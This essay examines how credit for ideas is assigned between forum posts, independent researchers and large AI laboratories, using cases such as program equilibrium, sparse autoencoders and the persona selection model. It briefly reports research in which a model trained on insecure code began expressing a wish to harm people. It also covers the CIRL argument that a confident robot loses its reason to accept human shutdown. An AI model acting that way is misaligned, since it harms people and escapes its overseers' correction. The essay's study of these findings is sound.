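The first step is to check that the two ideas are the same. One way is to write each as a single sentence and look for a situation in which one would be true and the other false, as with the two hypotheses above. Methods can be compared by listing their inputs, steps and outputs. Task arithmetic and the GPT-2-XL method both subtract one list of numbers from another, but they differ in nearly everything else. If the ideas differ, nobody has lost priority, though the later author may still owe the earlier one a mention as related work.

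If the ideas match, the most useful evidence shows what the later authors had seen and when they did their own work. Comments, links and conversations can show that they knew of the post, and dated drafts, code and emails can show that they had the idea before the post appeared. Sometimes a submission deadline is enough to show this without private records, as with inference-time intervention. Authors can also know about earlier work without copying it. Hendrycks had read the GPT-2-XL post before the representation engineering paper came out, but he and his coauthors found their vectors in a different way.

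Shared details, such as the name of a new concept, an example or an error, are better evidence that a post and a paper were not independent than shared ideas or conclusions are, provided that the problem did not require those details. Two groups testing chatbots under pressure might easily both think of a deadline, but it would be much stranger if both chose 17 minutes and made the same mistake in scoring the answers.

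One peculiar detail shared by two texts can be stronger evidence of copying than a long list of general similarities. Suppose that before comparing the texts, someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Chen's group copied Ben's procedure, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the general idea of a false deadline is 1.5 times as likely to appear in both texts if Chen's group copied as if it didn't, finding it in both raises the odds to 1.5 to 9, or about 14 percent. If the unusual 17-minute deadline is 20 times as likely under copying, finding that instead raises the original odds to 20 to 9, or about 69 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate them precisely in a real case.

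Shared background makes independent discovery more likely. By early 2023, researchers had been doing arithmetic on internal vectors for ten years, and language models were attracting a lot of attention. Several groups were likely to try steering the models at about the same time, so similar papers from that year are weak evidence of copying. Two groups would be less likely to have the same idea at once if it came from an unusual combination of fields.

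The later authors' response to a complaint is also weak evidence of whether they copied the idea. People who reached an idea independently usually lose little by adding a citation, and many do so when somebody sends them the earlier post. Refusing does not prove copying, because they may sincerely think the ideas are different or that posts do not need to be cited.

The evidence usually won't establish copying, but the earlier author can still receive credit. Chen's group could write, if it is true, that "Ortiz (2025) proposed a similar test, which we learned of after completing our experiments." This gives Ben a citation and acknowledges his earlier date, while preserving the group's claim to have worked independently. NeurIPS gives submissions that closely resemble contemporaneous work extra scrutiny for plagiarism and missing credit, so authors have a practical reason to include a similar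 statement.

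## When forum posts repeat academic work without citing it

Forum authors sometimes repeat work that academics published years earlier. Often they have searched for it but didn't find it because they didn't know the academic term for the idea. They then give the idea their own name, other forum users adopt it, and newcomers who search for that name find only forum posts. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, but a few cases are well documented, including one in which the forum author reported the mistake.

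### Program equilibrium

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The game theorist Caspar Oesterheld gave a simple version in a podcast interview, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). Each player can either take $1 or give the other player $3. If both give, each gets $3, but each player would get a dollar more by taking, whatever the other does.

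Now suppose each player submits a computer program to make the choice, and each program can read the other's source code first. A player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both get $3, and a player who switches to a program that behaves differently gets at most $1.

LessWrong users knew this rule as "quining cooperation", after quines, programs that print their own source code. In 2012, one user reported in the post *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"* that Moshe Tennenholtz had published the idea in 2004. The user had searched for earlier work and had asked Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician, to search too, but neither had used the right keywords. The user eventually found a related 2009 paper by Lance Fortnow by accident, probably while looking for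 research on decisions with limited computing time.

One commenter replied that people learn a field's keywords by joining a research group, which someone working alone cannot do. Another suggested reading promising papers for their discussion of background rather than their results. The author admitted to usually skipping introductions.

Tennenholtz was not the first either. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits Howard and McAfee with earlier versions of the same rule. Oesterheld thought that the setting dated from about 1984 and that academics had reinvented it about three times since. So academics had also overlooked one another's work, despite having better access to the literature than most forum users.

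The forum's new contribution was a less fragile way to cooperate. Under the old rule, an extra space in one program is enough to make both defect. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot plays against itself, this looks like an endless loop, since each copy has to work out what the other will do. A result in logic called Löb's theorem avoids the loop. It concerns any statement *P* and a formal system that includes basic arithmetic:

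*If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.*

Let *P* be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof of cooperation, so if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The proof system can prove this from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove *P* itself, so both copies find the proof and cooperate. This works even if the two programs differ in spacing or are written in different programming languages.

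Barasz and colleagues attribute this proof to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev and the older rule to the academics. They add their own program, PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but takes advantage of a program that always cooperates. Later researchers have kept using the FairBot argument. For example, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes it in an appendix.

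The 2014 paper therefore separates the old work from the new, but the forum's record is less clear. In *AI cooperation in practice*, an earlier post about programs that search for proofs, the user cousin_it wrote that "so far we only knew" how to get cooperation by quining. The post does not mention Tennenholtz, and a reader who finds it through a search could easily conclude that the forum invented both methods.

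### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism on LessWrong in August 2020 to address a problem with Bayesian learning. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and changes their probabilities as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees that the agent will do well assume that one of the hypotheses is true, which is unrealistic when the agent is much smaller than the world it is trying to predict.

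An infra-Bayesian agent works with sets of probability distributions and plans for the worst one in the set. Suppose a bet costs $4 and pays $10 if it rains. An agent that puts the chance of rain at exactly 45 percent values the bet at 50 cents and accepts. An agent that knows only that the chance is between 30 and 60 percent values the bet at between a loss of $1 and a gain of $2, so it declines if it plans for the worst case.

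Academics had been using ranges and sets of probabilities long before 2020. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* says these models have a long history, and the mathematics wiki nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* says Kosoy and Appel's main object generalises the "credal sets" of that literature. Kosoy and Appel did not hide the connection. The summary on LessWrong's topic page *Infra-Bayesianism* says the theory "builds on" imprecise probability. Infra-Bayesianism is therefore a much weaker example of uncited rediscovery than quining cooperation.

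An agent that uses a set of probability distributions needs a rule for changing the set when it learns something, and updating each distribution separately can make it abandon its own earlier plans. One forum user wrote that imprecise probability had never found a good rule and that infra-Bayesianism supplied one. But Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993, as one of infra-Bayesianism's authors acknowledged in a forum comment. That author said the main novelty was in how the theory combined imprecise probability with other ideas.

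Someone who reads only the first user's explanation will still credit the rule to the wrong people. The post *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa, now opens with a note that sends readers to a newer introduction by Brittany Gelb. The note is about outdated notation and teaching, not who was first.

### Stephen Casper's critique of interpretability research

In early 2023, Stephen Casper argued in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* that people who study interpretability for safety reasons had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several lines of academic work. He had often heard them advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much. In a survey of methods for understanding neural networks that he had recently coauthored, only four of the 21 subsections drew substantially on work from the safety community.

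| Work by safety researchers | Older work that Casper compares it to |
|---|---|
| "Polysemantic" neurons and "superposition" (2017–2020) | "Entangled" representations (2012) |
| Softmax linear units, which make neurons in a layer compete (2022) | Lateral inhibition, which the image classifier AlexNet used in 2012 |
| Contrast-consistent search, a way of detecting dishonest answers from a model's activations (2022) | Other methods of probing activations without labels (for example, from 2021) |
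| Working out the algorithm inside a network by hand | Program synthesis, in which software writes a program to fit given behaviour |

Several of these examples come from papers and laboratory reports, so Casper's criticism was aimed less at forum posts themselves than at a community that talked on the forum.

Casper's most detailed example is polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. He thought that Chris Olah and colleagues had mostly renamed entanglement, which was already the standard term. They mentioned the entanglement literature in 2020 but did not cite any of it. He added that related researchers covered that literature much more thoroughly in 2022.

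The overlap is less complete for superposition, meaning that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A network with two features and two neurons can spread each feature across both neurons, so its representation is entangled but not in superposition. This narrower idea also had precedents. Casper cites a 1989 study of how a system can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, and a 2016 paper that had already applied the words "polysemous" and "superposition" to word vectors.

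The program synthesis example is weaker. One commenter thought that interpretability researchers might benefit from reading about program synthesis, but that calling their work a reinvention was "far too strong". That seems right, because Casper showed that they had neglected a neighbouring field, not that they had published its results under a new name.

Another reader voted the post down because reframing and reinventing can be valuable. Casper agreed that some reframing is productive but thought the new vocabulary here had confused and isolated newcomers. Merton's point that rediscovery helps spread and confirm a finding supports the reader's view, but the benefit is smaller if nobody notices that the two findings are the same. Researchers who know only the word "superposition", for example, will not find methods published under "disentanglement".

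Other commenters supported Casper with their own examples. One suspected that causal scrubbing, a way of testing explanations of a network's behaviour, repeated work on causal abstraction by Geiger, Icard and Potts, though this commenter had not examined the two closely.

### Two interpretability communities

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a historical explanation for such gaps. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when most interpretability research was about images and the dominant method highlighted the pixels that influenced a classifier. His approach was new in that field. When he and others turned to language models in 2021, natural language processing (NLP) researchers had been pursuing similar goals since at least 2016.

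The newcomers working on mechanistic interpretability seldom met NLP researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 most of this research appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some alignment researchers opposed publishing it more widely because they feared that would speed up dangerous AI. The newcomers may have assumed that NLP researchers stayed off the forums because they were not interested, but many NLP researchers did not know the other community existed.

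Activation patching is one example of misplaced credit. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies some of its internal activations from one run into the other, and checks how the output changes. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited the technique to a paper from that year known as ROME, but two groups, led by Vig and Geiger, had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Guides like this often begin their history of language model interpretability in 2021 or 2022, so people who learn the subject from them may not know there is older work to cite.

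Saphra and Wiegreffe also collected public complaints from NLP researchers. Yonatan Belinkov welcomed the October 2023 representation engineering paper as important work but wrote that it failed to engage with about five years of research on its topics. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of that paper, had complained about thin related work under Turner's steering post a few months earlier. The representation engineering paper was on arXiv, so forum publishing alone cannot explain Belinkov's complaint.

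These examples show that researchers missed relevant literature, but not how often. Many of the complaints are single posts on social media. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers into the two communities by their lead authors' backgrounds and contacts. They also credit the newer community with much of the field's popularity and see signs that the two are coming together, such as shared workshops. A later sign is the author list of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which includes Casper, Nanda and Atticus Geiger, whose early work on activation patching Nanda had overlooked in his guide.

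### The exchange about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in a 2016 paper. CIRL models a human and a robot as partners in a game. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it, so the robot has to learn this from the human's behaviour.

A robot that is unsure what a human wants can have a reason to let the human stop it. Suppose it thinks an action is equally likely to gain 10 points or lose 6. Acting without asking is worth 2 points on average. If the human reliably vetoes the action when it would do harm, asking first is worth 5 on average, because the robot gets either 10 or nothing. Forum critics objected that the robot loses this reason once it has learned all it can about what the human wants, even if its conclusions are wrong.

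Around 2025, about a decade after the CIRL paper, Hadfield-Menell complained on Twitter that LessWrong users had for years sought him out to argue that CIRL does not solve alignment, though he had never claimed it did. He had meant it as a language for precisely describing a class of alignment problems. He had discussed its purpose in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI (Perry, 2019, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*).

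Oliver Habryka of LessWrong replied that the forum had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments on CIRL, so nobody could fairly say that it had dismissed the idea. Discussion began the year the paper came out. *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016), posted that September, drew 29 comments in the wider forum archive. Habryka also argued that people were mostly answering Russell, who had a much larger audience and made broader claims for the approach. He could find no LessWrong comment by Hadfield-Menell trying to correct them. Hadfield-Menell answered that he had explained the idea to many forum users in person and expected a hostile reception if he posted.

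Hadfield-Menell was mainly complaining that people had misread him. Habryka's figures are a good answer to a complaint of neglect, but they don't show whether people understood the work, since many posts can share the same misreading. Lawrence Chan, who had worked in the same research group as Hadfield-Menell, guessed that the typical forum commenter had not read the paper. He added that academic reviewers often made a similar mistake by treating a framework as an algorithm.

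Being misread is also different from being denied credit. Forum users discussed CIRL under its own name and knew who had written the paper. One of Hadfield-Menell's examples does involve credit. He said that a 2018 workshop paper by Ryan Carey cited a 2017 paper that Hadfield-Menell wrote with Smitha Milli, but presented the problem of a robot with a mistaken model of human preferences as an addition to it. The 2017 paper had already studied that problem. If this account is right, Carey cited the earlier paper but gave it too little credit.

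Another participant complained that academics who had recently moved into alignment often failed to read the technical work on LessWrong, and Hadfield-Menell agreed that many newcomers had not studied the existing work. He also said that how LessWrong users treated people like him affected how much he cited the forum and whether he recommended it to his students. A bad reception for academic work on the forum can therefore lead academics to cite forum work less.

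### When comments can correct the record

In the dispute over activation steering, one defence of the post was that it resembled a manuscript under review, with the comments as the reviews. Comments can correct missing references if a reader knows the older work and the author promptly adds the reference to the post.

Comments may be better at checking an argument than at checking whether it is new. In the comments on *AI cooperation in practice*, readers questioned individual steps of the proof and asked whether it would be short enough for the programs to find. Apparently nobody told the author about Tennenholtz, since discovering the academic literature in 2012 came as a surprise. A journal editor can ask a game theorist to review a paper about game theory, but forum commenters choose themselves, and many have read the same posts as the author.

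Referees miss earlier work too, as the repeated reinvention of program equilibrium shows. But an editor can refuse to publish a paper until its authors have dealt with a missing reference, while a forum author can ignore a comment that points one out. The correction may then stay far down the page, where a reader checking a citation is unlikely to see it. Readers are also likely to miss a correction in a separate post unless the original links to it.

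The most useful correction is a dated note at the top of the original post. For quining cooperation, it could read, "Tennenholtz (2004) describes this rule under the name *program equilibrium*." This credits the earlier author and gives readers the keyword missing from two earlier literature searches. The original wording should remain available so people can still see what the author claimed at the time.

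Forum authors who excuse missing references by calling a post a draft cannot also treat it as a publication when they claim to have been first. If they want credit from the date of the first version, they should complete the related work section as they would after peer review.

Even a prompt correction does not reach people who have already relied on the original. If Nanda added the 2020 papers to his guide, new readers would see the right source for activation patching, but papers that had already copied the credit to ROME would not change. Names are even harder to change. The discussion of related work had improved by 2022, but researchers still use "polysemanticity" and "superposition", so anyone looking for the older literature has to know to search for "entanglement" as well.

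## How work by large laboratories draws credit away from independent researchers

A large laboratory can cite an independent researcher properly and still receive most of the credit. In the invented example of the false-deadline test, Chen's group at a large laboratory cites Ben's forum post. Suppose that 200 later papers use the test and all cite Chen's paper, because it has results on several models, a public demonstration and an announcement that reached a large audience. Twenty of them also cite Ben's post. Counting the citation in Chen's paper, Ben ends up with 21, perhaps more than if the laboratory had ignored him. But most readers think of the test as Chen's, even though nobody has broken a citation rule.

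Two real cases, both involving Anthropic, have some of these features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It converts a list of activations, *x*, into a list of feature strengths, *c*, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild *x* from *c*:

*c = ReLU(Wx + b)*

*rebuilt x = Dc*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *D* to make this total as small as possible:

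*loss = squared error in rebuilding x + α × sum of the feature strengths*

The second term penalises the network for using many features at once, so each feature tends to have a narrower meaning. It also introduces an error. For example, if a network with one feature has to rebuild the number 2 and the penalty equals its answer, answering 2 gives a loss of 0 + 2 = 2, but answering 1.5 gives a loss of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, so the network learns to answer too low.

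The underlying mathematics is much older than language models. In 1996 and 1997, Bruno Olshausen and David Field published work on sparse coding, which represents data as combinations of a few elements from a large dictionary. Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a language model's activations in 2021. In September 2022, Anthropic's paper on superposition listed dictionary learning as one of three ways to find features in a network that stores more features than it has neurons.

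Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge worked on the problem at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and posted an interim report on LessWrong in December 2022. They made artificial activations by mixing 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. A simple sparse autoencoder recovered the features, which slightly surprised them. They also tried it on a 31-million-parameter language model, but the results looked different from those on the artificial data, and they could not confirm that they had found real features. They called the work preliminary and released it quickly so that others could build on it.

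A researcher at Anthropic commented under the report that people there had recently been working on very similar things, with more attention to improving the method and applying it to real data. The comment is good evidence that Anthropic's work was already under way, though it doesn't show when that work began. The groups were also in contact, and Sharkey's group thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, for comments on the report.

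In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and three colleagues, including Sharkey, applied the method to two small public language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They had a language model describe what activated each feature, then tested how well the description predicted the feature's activity on other text. By this measure, the features were easier to interpret than single neurons or the output of older statistical methods, although the advantage nearly disappeared in the final layer. They wrote that they were building on Sharkey's report, but dated it 2023 instead of 2022.

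Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) followed on 4 October 2023. The Anthropic group studied a language model with a single layer, but trained their autoencoders on 8 billion data points, compared with about 7 million in one of Cunningham and colleagues' experiments. The Anthropic group trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features and built a website where readers could browse them. The paper had 24 authors.

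Bricken and colleagues credited the others fairly. They described their approach as similar to Sharkey's, and noted "interim reports which independently investigated the sparse autoencoder approach", leading up to Cunningham's paper. They also accurately presented the independent work as a response to Anthropic's earlier paper on superposition. Sharkey's group opened its report with Anthropic's results, so the independent researchers owed the laboratory some credit too.

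A member of Cunningham's team wrote that both their group and Anthropic had followed Sharkey's lead, but did not know how directly Sharkey's report had inspired Anthropic. The team member said both groups were pleasantly surprised to learn of each other's work, which served as a form of replication. Cunningham's group had mostly examined the stream of information that passes between a model's layers, while Anthropic had examined the neurons inside a layer. One reader called it a period of multiple discovery.

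Fair citations in Anthropic's paper did not prevent some readers from getting the order of publication wrong. A reviewer on LessWrong mistook the December 2022 report for a reproduction of Anthropic's results. After a reply pointed out the dates, the reviewer apologised, said the report now seemed more impressive, and rewrote the review to call it an early paper that Anthropic then built on. This may slightly overcredit the report, because Anthropic was probably already working on the method. But people who hear about the laboratory's version first are likely to make the reviewer's original mistake.

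Citation counts are a poor way to compare the three works because Cunningham's paper is on arXiv, while the other two are web pages that databases built on DOIs can easily miss. Anthropic's paper had no more outside peer review before publication than Sharkey's report did, but a laboratory's name may make a web page look like a proper source. That could be why the introductions to Shu's and Wehner's surveys each cite an Anthropic web report but no forum post.

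### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 23 February 2026) offered a theory of why AI assistants often behave like people. A language model first learns to predict text, and to do this well it has to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this view, someone using a chatbot is mostly talking to that character.

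The theory treats each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like:

*new probability of a character ∝ old probability × chance that the character would respond this way*

Suppose that developers train a model to write insecure code when nobody has asked for it. With invented numbers, a single example changes the probabilities like this:

| Character | Before | Chance of writing the code | After |
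|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 16% |
| Careless | 9% | 20% | 56% |
| Competent and honest | 90% | 1% | 28% |

This would explain why, in one experiment, a model trained on insecure code began to express a wish to harm people, and why the effect goes away if the user's request in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code. An honest programmer might write insecure code on request, so those examples are no longer evidence of malice.

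When Marks and colleagues described the persona selection model, they wrote, "We claim no originality for the ideas presented here". They cited six earlier works, including posts by the pseudonymous writers janus (2022) and nostalgebraist (2025), and said their aim was to "articulate and name the idea", discuss the evidence and consider its consequences. This credit is unusually clear. However, Anthropic's shorter summary for the public, *The persona selection model*, mentions "ideas discussed by many others" without naming any of them, so a journalist who read only the summary would not learn about the earlier work by janus or nostalgebraist.

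Forum readers mostly liked the post. One praised it for not claiming originality but thought it was a year or two behind the best thinking on the subject. Another commenter, asked for something more recent to read, said that people mostly had to learn the latest thinking by talking to others in person. A writer who had used a similar metaphor in an earlier post mentioned this but still found the new post's synthesis and additions impressive. When somebody noticed that the post did not cite Tice and colleagues' work on alignment pretraining, an author apologised and added the citation.

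The main criticism was that almost any result could have fitted the theory. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so if the trained model had stayed friendly, the authors could have said the theory predicted this. One author replied that the comparison that matters is with the model before training. In the table, "careless" is the most likely character after training, but the probability of "malicious" rises from 1 to 16 percent. The critic wanted predictions the authors had recorded in advance. This is a reasonable request, since the theory now has a name and a growing number of users.

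### Whose name later writers use

One reader said they would now use the Anthropic post by Marks and colleagues by default to explain to people why language models behave as they do. If many people do this, newcomers will learn the idea from that post and will probably cite it.

*R²A* (2026), a paper about controlling a model's persona, cites only Marks, Lindsey and Olah when it introduces the persona selection model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that models detect emotion in text equally well before and after assistant training, and counted this as support for the persona selection model. Successful predictions like this are likely to raise the standing of whoever is credited with the theory.

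Other papers divide the credit between Marks and colleagues and earlier work. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) cites Shanahan and colleagues for the earlier idea that models can express many personas, and Marks and colleagues for the account of how training selects one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, traces the insight to the "simulator framework", which janus's post set out, but describes the persona selection model as a new theory by Marks and colleagues.

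Less formal writing also varies in whom it credits. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an explainer on the EA Forum, uses Anthropic's name for the idea but recommends nostalgebraist and janus as well as Anthropic. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask?*, a LessWrong post, notes that Anthropic's post "summarizes and elaborates on prior work". By contrast, Envisioning's *Persona Selection Model*, an entry in a consultancy's online glossary, credits Marks and colleagues at Anthropic with proposing the theory.

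All of these use the new name, so they can't show how many writers still describe the idea in older terms and cite older sources. But they do show that summaries sometimes leave out a disclaimer of originality. Marks and colleagues gave the idea a name that others could look up and cite, and citations of that name lead to their post.

### Affiliation, promotion and citations

Nobody seems to have applied Merton's proposed test of the Matthew effect to alignment posts and laboratory papers that contain the same idea. The closest evidence is about AI papers in general.

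Several studies compare papers by their connection to companies. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, grouped about 230,000 AI papers by their authors' employers, and *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) makes a similar comparison in that field. Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used acknowledgements to identify who had funded nearly 50,000 conference papers. Two other studies match similar papers. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) compares conferences, and Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied papers shared by two popular Twitter accounts.

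| Study | Papers compared | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Färber and Tampakis | Company and university | Average of 83.6 for company papers after 2012, almost five times the university average |
| *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* | Industry, mixed and academic | Averages of 23, 11 and 10 |
| Gnewuch and colleagues | Industry-funded, otherwise funded and unfunded, 2018–2022 | 12%, 4% and 2% highly cited |
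| *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* | General machine learning conferences and language-processing conferences, matched by content | About 75% more at the general conferences |
| Weissburg and colleagues | Shared by an influencer and not shared, matched | Medians of 24 and 14 for one account, 31 and 12 for the other |

The company comparisons show a large gap but not its cause. Company papers may be better on average, use more computing power, or cover more popular topics. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that companies hire academics who are already successful. Those academics' papers might have drawn just as many citations if written at a university. The computer vision study ruled out only one explanation, that industry papers do better because they more often come with code or data.

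Färber and Tampakis found that most papers in every group had few or no citations, so a small number of very popular papers accounts for much of the gap in average citations. In computer vision, industry papers' share of citations was twice their share of papers, but there were so few of them that this was only 8 percent of all citations.

Gnewuch and colleagues also found that industry-funded papers disproportionately cite other industry-funded papers and newer work. The bias toward industry-funded papers was small, about 2 percent. The bias toward newer work could matter more for forum authors, because a laboratory's version of an idea is usually newer than theirs.

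The conference study comes closer to isolating the effect of where a paper appears. To check whether differences between authors explained the gap, the researchers looked only at the 4,015 people who had published at both kinds of conference, and the gap remained. But people may send their best work to the general conferences, which would produce the same pattern. The study also compared conferences, not employers, so although it makes it more plausible that the same research would draw more attention on a laboratory's website than on a forum, it doesn't test that directly.

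*Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (Morgan, Economou and colleagues, 2018) examined the hiring of 5,032 academics across all 205 US computer science departments that award PhDs. New staff carry ideas from the department where they trained to the one that hires them, and a few prestigious departments train many of the people others hire. Research from those departments therefore spreads faster and further than work of similar quality from elsewhere. Part of this result is theoretical, but it shows how prestige could matter even if nobody judges a paper by its authors' employer. Independent researchers have no former students to spread their ideas in this way.

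### What the influencer study shows about cause

Weissburg and colleagues matched each paper shared by the influencers AK and Aran Komatsuzaki to one from the same year and venue, with a similar topic and a similar number of similarly prominent authors. They described the median citation counts of the shared papers as two to three times those of the matched papers, but the ratios are about 1.7 for AK and 2.6 for Komatsuzaki. Half of the papers had been shared within a day of reaching arXiv, so the influencers were not simply choosing papers that already had many citations.

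They could still have been choosing better papers. To check, Weissburg and colleagues compared conference review scores and found no significant difference, but scores were available for only 939 of 7,222 pairs. They then used the scores to adjust for qualities they could not measure directly:

*effect = (share highly cited − share highly scored, for papers the influencers shared) − (the same difference for other papers)*

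In a hypothetical example, 60 percent of the shared papers are in the top half for citations and 52 percent are in the top half for review scores, compared with 42 and 49 percent of the other papers. The unadjusted gap in citations is 18 percentage points, and subtracting the 3-point gap in review scores gives an adjusted effect of 15 points. In the real data, the unadjusted gap was 19 points for reaching the top half for citations and 9 points for reaching the top tenth. The adjusted effects were smaller but still clearly above zero.

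The adjustment works only if hidden qualities such as novelty affect review scores and citations in the same way. That is doubtful, because reviewers may be less impressed than other researchers by a paper that is exciting or easy to use, and influencers may be good at spotting such papers. Randomised trials avoid this problem and have found no significant effect of tweets on citations, but they were done in other fields. Promotion by these accounts probably increased citations, but by less than the raw medians suggest.

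The study also did not match authors by employer. Three of the five authors whose papers Komatsuzaki shared most (Quoc Le, Yi Tay and Mostafa Dehghani) worked at Google for most of the period, so some of the apparent effect of sharing could be due to affiliation. The study covered only papers, mostly from arXiv, so it can't show whether promotion would help a forum post as much.

### The case for crediting the laboratory

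Scaling up and testing an idea is real research, and it often decides whether anyone should believe the idea. Sharkey's December 2022 report did not show whether sparse autoencoders worked on language models, because it covered only one model and the results were unclear. The two 2023 papers gave people much better reasons to use the method. Bricken and colleagues found that training on more data made the features easier to interpret, which a group with a small budget could not easily have learned. They also published advice on training autoencoders.

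Laboratories can run some tests that outsiders cannot. The persona selection post reports an experiment in which a coin flip decides whether the user asks a harmless probability question or asks for help poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's text with "heads", the harmless outcome, 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Before assistant training, the model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances across many versions of the test. Only Anthropic could make this comparison, because it has not released that earlier version of the model.

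Industry research may also earn some of its citations by being more original. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists a 2024 study which found that papers from industrial teams were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited, and introduced more of the best-performing models. But researchers usually call a paper disruptive when later papers cite it without citing the works in its own reference list. In the invented example, 180 of the 200 papers that use the test cite Chen but not Ben. If Ben's post were Chen's only reference, the usual formula would give:

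*disruption = (180 − 20) / 200 = 0.8*

Chen's paper would score 1, the maximum, in a database that had no record of Ben's post. A high score can therefore mean either that a paper started a new line of work or that it is credited in place of earlier work.

Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, found less dominance by large companies when they studied ideas instead of whole papers. For each technical term, they took the papers citing an earlier paper with the term in its abstract, and calculated the share that used it in their own abstracts. The terms that spread most easily were divided about evenly among large technology companies, universities and collaborations between the two. This suggests that a company's name is not enough to make an idea catch on. The result doesn't show who gets the credit, because a term can spread through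 a company's paper after someone else invented it.

Attention from a laboratory can also help the original author. The LessWrong reviewer went back to Sharkey's report after hearing about Anthropic's results, and thought more highly of it once the dates were clear. Marks and colleagues' post lists earlier authors, some of whom its readers would probably never have found otherwise. A citation from a well-known laboratory may help an independent researcher get funding, and laboratories have hired some independent authors. Ben can gain from Chen's paper in the same way, even though his share of the credit for the test falls.

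These are good reasons to credit laboratories for what they add, but not to leave out the people whose work they built on. Cunningham's group also tested sparse autoencoders on real language models, and published before Anthropic with far fewer people. A later author could credit all three groups in one sentence by writing that Sharkey's group recovered known features from artificial data in 2022, and that Cunningham's and Bricken's groups extended the method to language models in 2023.

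## Pseudonymous and anonymous authors

A pseudonym is an invented name that an author keeps using, so readers can connect the author's works. An anonymous author gives no lasting name, so readers have to judge each piece on its own.

nostalgebraist, who writes fiction and essays about AI, has built a reputation under a pseudonym. The author's LessWrong page lists posts from August 2020 to April 2026 and shows 9,146 karma. Readers who liked the early posts know whose later ones to look for, even if they have no idea who the author is.

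Anonymous work can receive credit too, but the credit doesn't accumulate. In 2011, someone posted a proof about permutations on 4chan, a message board where most people post without a username. Three mathematicians wrote it up in 2018 and listed "Anonymous 4chan Poster" as the first author. But nobody can tell what else that person has written, and anyone could claim to be the poster.

### Why authors hide their names

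Some authors use a pseudonym because of their job. William Sealy Gosset, a brewer at Guinness, published his statistical work as "Student" because the company restricted what its employees could publish. The blogger Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, said in 2020 that he hid his surname partly to keep patients from finding his blog and partly because he had received death threats.

Gwern Branwen gave a different reason in a 2024 interview, that readers cannot easily categorize and dismiss a pseudonymous writer without first reading at least some of the work. A pseudonym might therefore protect someone without credentials from the kind of prejudice that Haldane feared his student Roy would face. But a reader who relies on credentials to decide what to read may skip a post by an unknown username.

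Someone who wants to criticise their own laboratory may prefer to be fully anonymous, because a long series of posts under one pseudonym gives colleagues more clues to who wrote them. However, readers then have no earlier posts from which to judge whether the critic is reliable.

### The logit lens

nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT* on LessWrong on 31 August 2020. The post introduced the logit lens, a way of seeing what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its computation.

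Researchers also call a token's activations at a given layer its hidden state. In GPT-2, each layer adds an update:

*new state = old state + update*

After the last layer, the output matrix converts the state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. In the largest version of GPT-2, there are 48 layers, 1,600 numbers in each state and 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the output step to a state from an earlier layer:

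*LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) × W*

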